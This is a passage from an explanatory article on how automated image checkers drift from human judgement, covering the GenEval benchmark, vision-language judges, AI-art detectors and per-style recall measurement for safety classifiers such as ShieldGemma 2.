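| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores for the two oldest generators were within about three points of human scores, but its score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was 17.7 points too low. As a result, GenEval ranked Gemini behind Bagel and Qwen-Image, although people ranked it first of the six generators. GenEval rejected about 25% of Gemini's images and people rejected only about 7%, so at least seven in ten of GenEval's rejections of Gemini's images were probably wrong.

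A later audit gives similar evidence. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making generators follow complex prompts, reports that GenEval rejected 227 of the method's pictures, but GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. The audit used another model instead of people to judge the pictures, and it covered only rejected pictures, so it can't show how many incorrect ones GenEval accepted.

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, meaning that the scoring program stays the same while the generators' pictures change. In their example, the detector missed a dining table in an image generated by Bagel. COCO's dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them, so viewpoint and context seem to have mattered more than artistic style. The study doesn't break its results down by style, so the drift is good evidence of distribution shift but not of a particular weakness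 on artwork.

Replacing the detector with a vision-language model doesn't remove the problem. Kamath and colleagues tested three such models, released between August 2024 and September 2025, by asking each whether a picture showed everything in the prompt. Each model's answers matched people's judgments well on pictures from generators older than the model, but less and less well on pictures from newer ones.

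Their own method, Soft-TIFA, drifted less. It asks a separate question about each of the *N* details in the prompt and combines the probabilities *P*_i that the model gives to the correct answers:

score = (*P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*_N)^(1/*N*).

If a model gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 for the three details in "two metal toys", the score is 0.55. An ordinary average would be 0.67, so one missing detail lowers this score more than it would lower an average. Kamath and colleagues suggest that short questions about single details may be less sensitive to changes in the pictures, but expect this method could drift too.

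Unusual content is another weakness. *FineGRAIN* (2025) describes a vision-language judge that came close to human performance on counting objects, but disagreed with people on more than half of the pictures in the "Surreal" category. Both gave yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would have done at least as well. The test used only prompts on which at least one generator succeeded and another failed, which made it harder than everyday use. A surreal picture can also be photorealistic, so this result concerns strange scenes as much as style.

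### Detecting AI-made artwork

An AI-image detector looks for differences between human-made and AI-generated pictures, so it doesn't need to know whether a picture shows a horse. Those differences may not be the same in paintings as in photographs.

Detectors vary widely in how well they distinguish AI art from human art. In *Organic or Diffused* (2024), the commercial detector Hive classified 98.0% of the images correctly and never mistook human art for AI art. Optic missed only 1.2% of the AI images but wrongly flagged 24.5% of the human artworks, and Illuminarty wrongly flagged 67.4%. The six open-source detectors didn't transfer well to art, and all had an accuracy below 55.5%, hardly better than guessing. The study also found that images from the generator Firefly were the hardest to detect.

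False alarms matter a great deal when most submissions are made by people. If an art competition received 900 human-made pictures and 100 AI-made ones, Optic, at its error rates, would flag about 220 of the human-made pictures and 99 of the AI-made ones. More than two thirds of the flagged pictures would therefore be human-made.

Detectors trained on art can be accurate on the styles they were trained on. Li and Stamp (2025), in *Detecting AI-generated Artwork*, trained several kinds of model on baroque, cubist and expressionist pictures, and the best one told AI art from human art with 97.6% accuracy. The test used the same three styles, so it doesn't show how well the model would do on a manga page or a watercolour.

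All these figures are for artwork. Measuring how much accuracy a detector loses because of style would also require matched results on photographs. The figures also date from 2024 and early 2025. Generators have changed since then, so a detector's old score on art is a poor guide to how well it performs now.

### When users start asking for illustrations

A checker's overall score depends on the mix of styles it receives. If *w*_s is the share of violating images in style *s* and *r*_s is the checker's recall on that style, then

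overall recall = Σ *w*_s × *r*_s, summed over the styles.

A hypothetical safety classifier catches 90% of violating photographs and 60% of violating illustrations. The table shows how its results on 1,000 violating images change as illustrations become more common.

| Illustrations among violating images | Photographs caught | Illustrations caught | Overall recall | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
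| 10% | 810 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 87% | 130 |
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 75% | 250 |

The classifier is the same in both rows, but it misses almost twice as many violations in the second. A developer who had published only the 87% figure would have no warning of this. With separate figures for photographs and illustrations, the developer could calculate the new overall recall as soon as the mix changed.

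Measuring recall separately for each style requires enough test images in each. To measure a recall of about 60% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, testers need about 370 violating illustrations. If only 10% of violating images are illustrations, a random sample would need about 3,700 violating images to include that many. Testers need fewer images if they collect a fixed number in each style and apply the weights *w*_s afterwards.

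Google's internal test of ShieldGemma 2 has about 500 images per policy. For the sexual content policy, about 195 of these are violations. If those were divided equally among ten styles, each style would have about 20. A measured recall of 90% on one style would then be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, so the test could reveal only the largest weaknesses.

The test images should also come from the generator that the checker will monitor. Qu and colleagues trained a classifier, PerspectiveVision, on most of the UnsafeBench images, including the generated ones. It had an F1 of 0.84 on held-out UnsafeBench images but 0.68 on a separate collection of 800 images from several generators. Some of the drop may be because the two collections label borderline images differently, but a good result on one generator's images doesn't guarantee a good result on another's.

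People need to label some of the pictures that the checker passed as well as those it flagged, because the flagged ones show only false alarms, not missed violations. Misses may be rare, and if one in 1,000 passed pictures breaks a rule, reviewers will look at about 1,000 pictures for each miss they find. Prompts that ask for borderline content in each style produce useful examples faster, but the results then describe difficult requests instead of typical ones. The results also don't measure how well a checker handles people who try to evade it.

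A checker needs a new test with each new version of a generator, even if the checker itself hasn't changed. GenEval's scores drifted away from people's judgements even though its detector had stayed the same.
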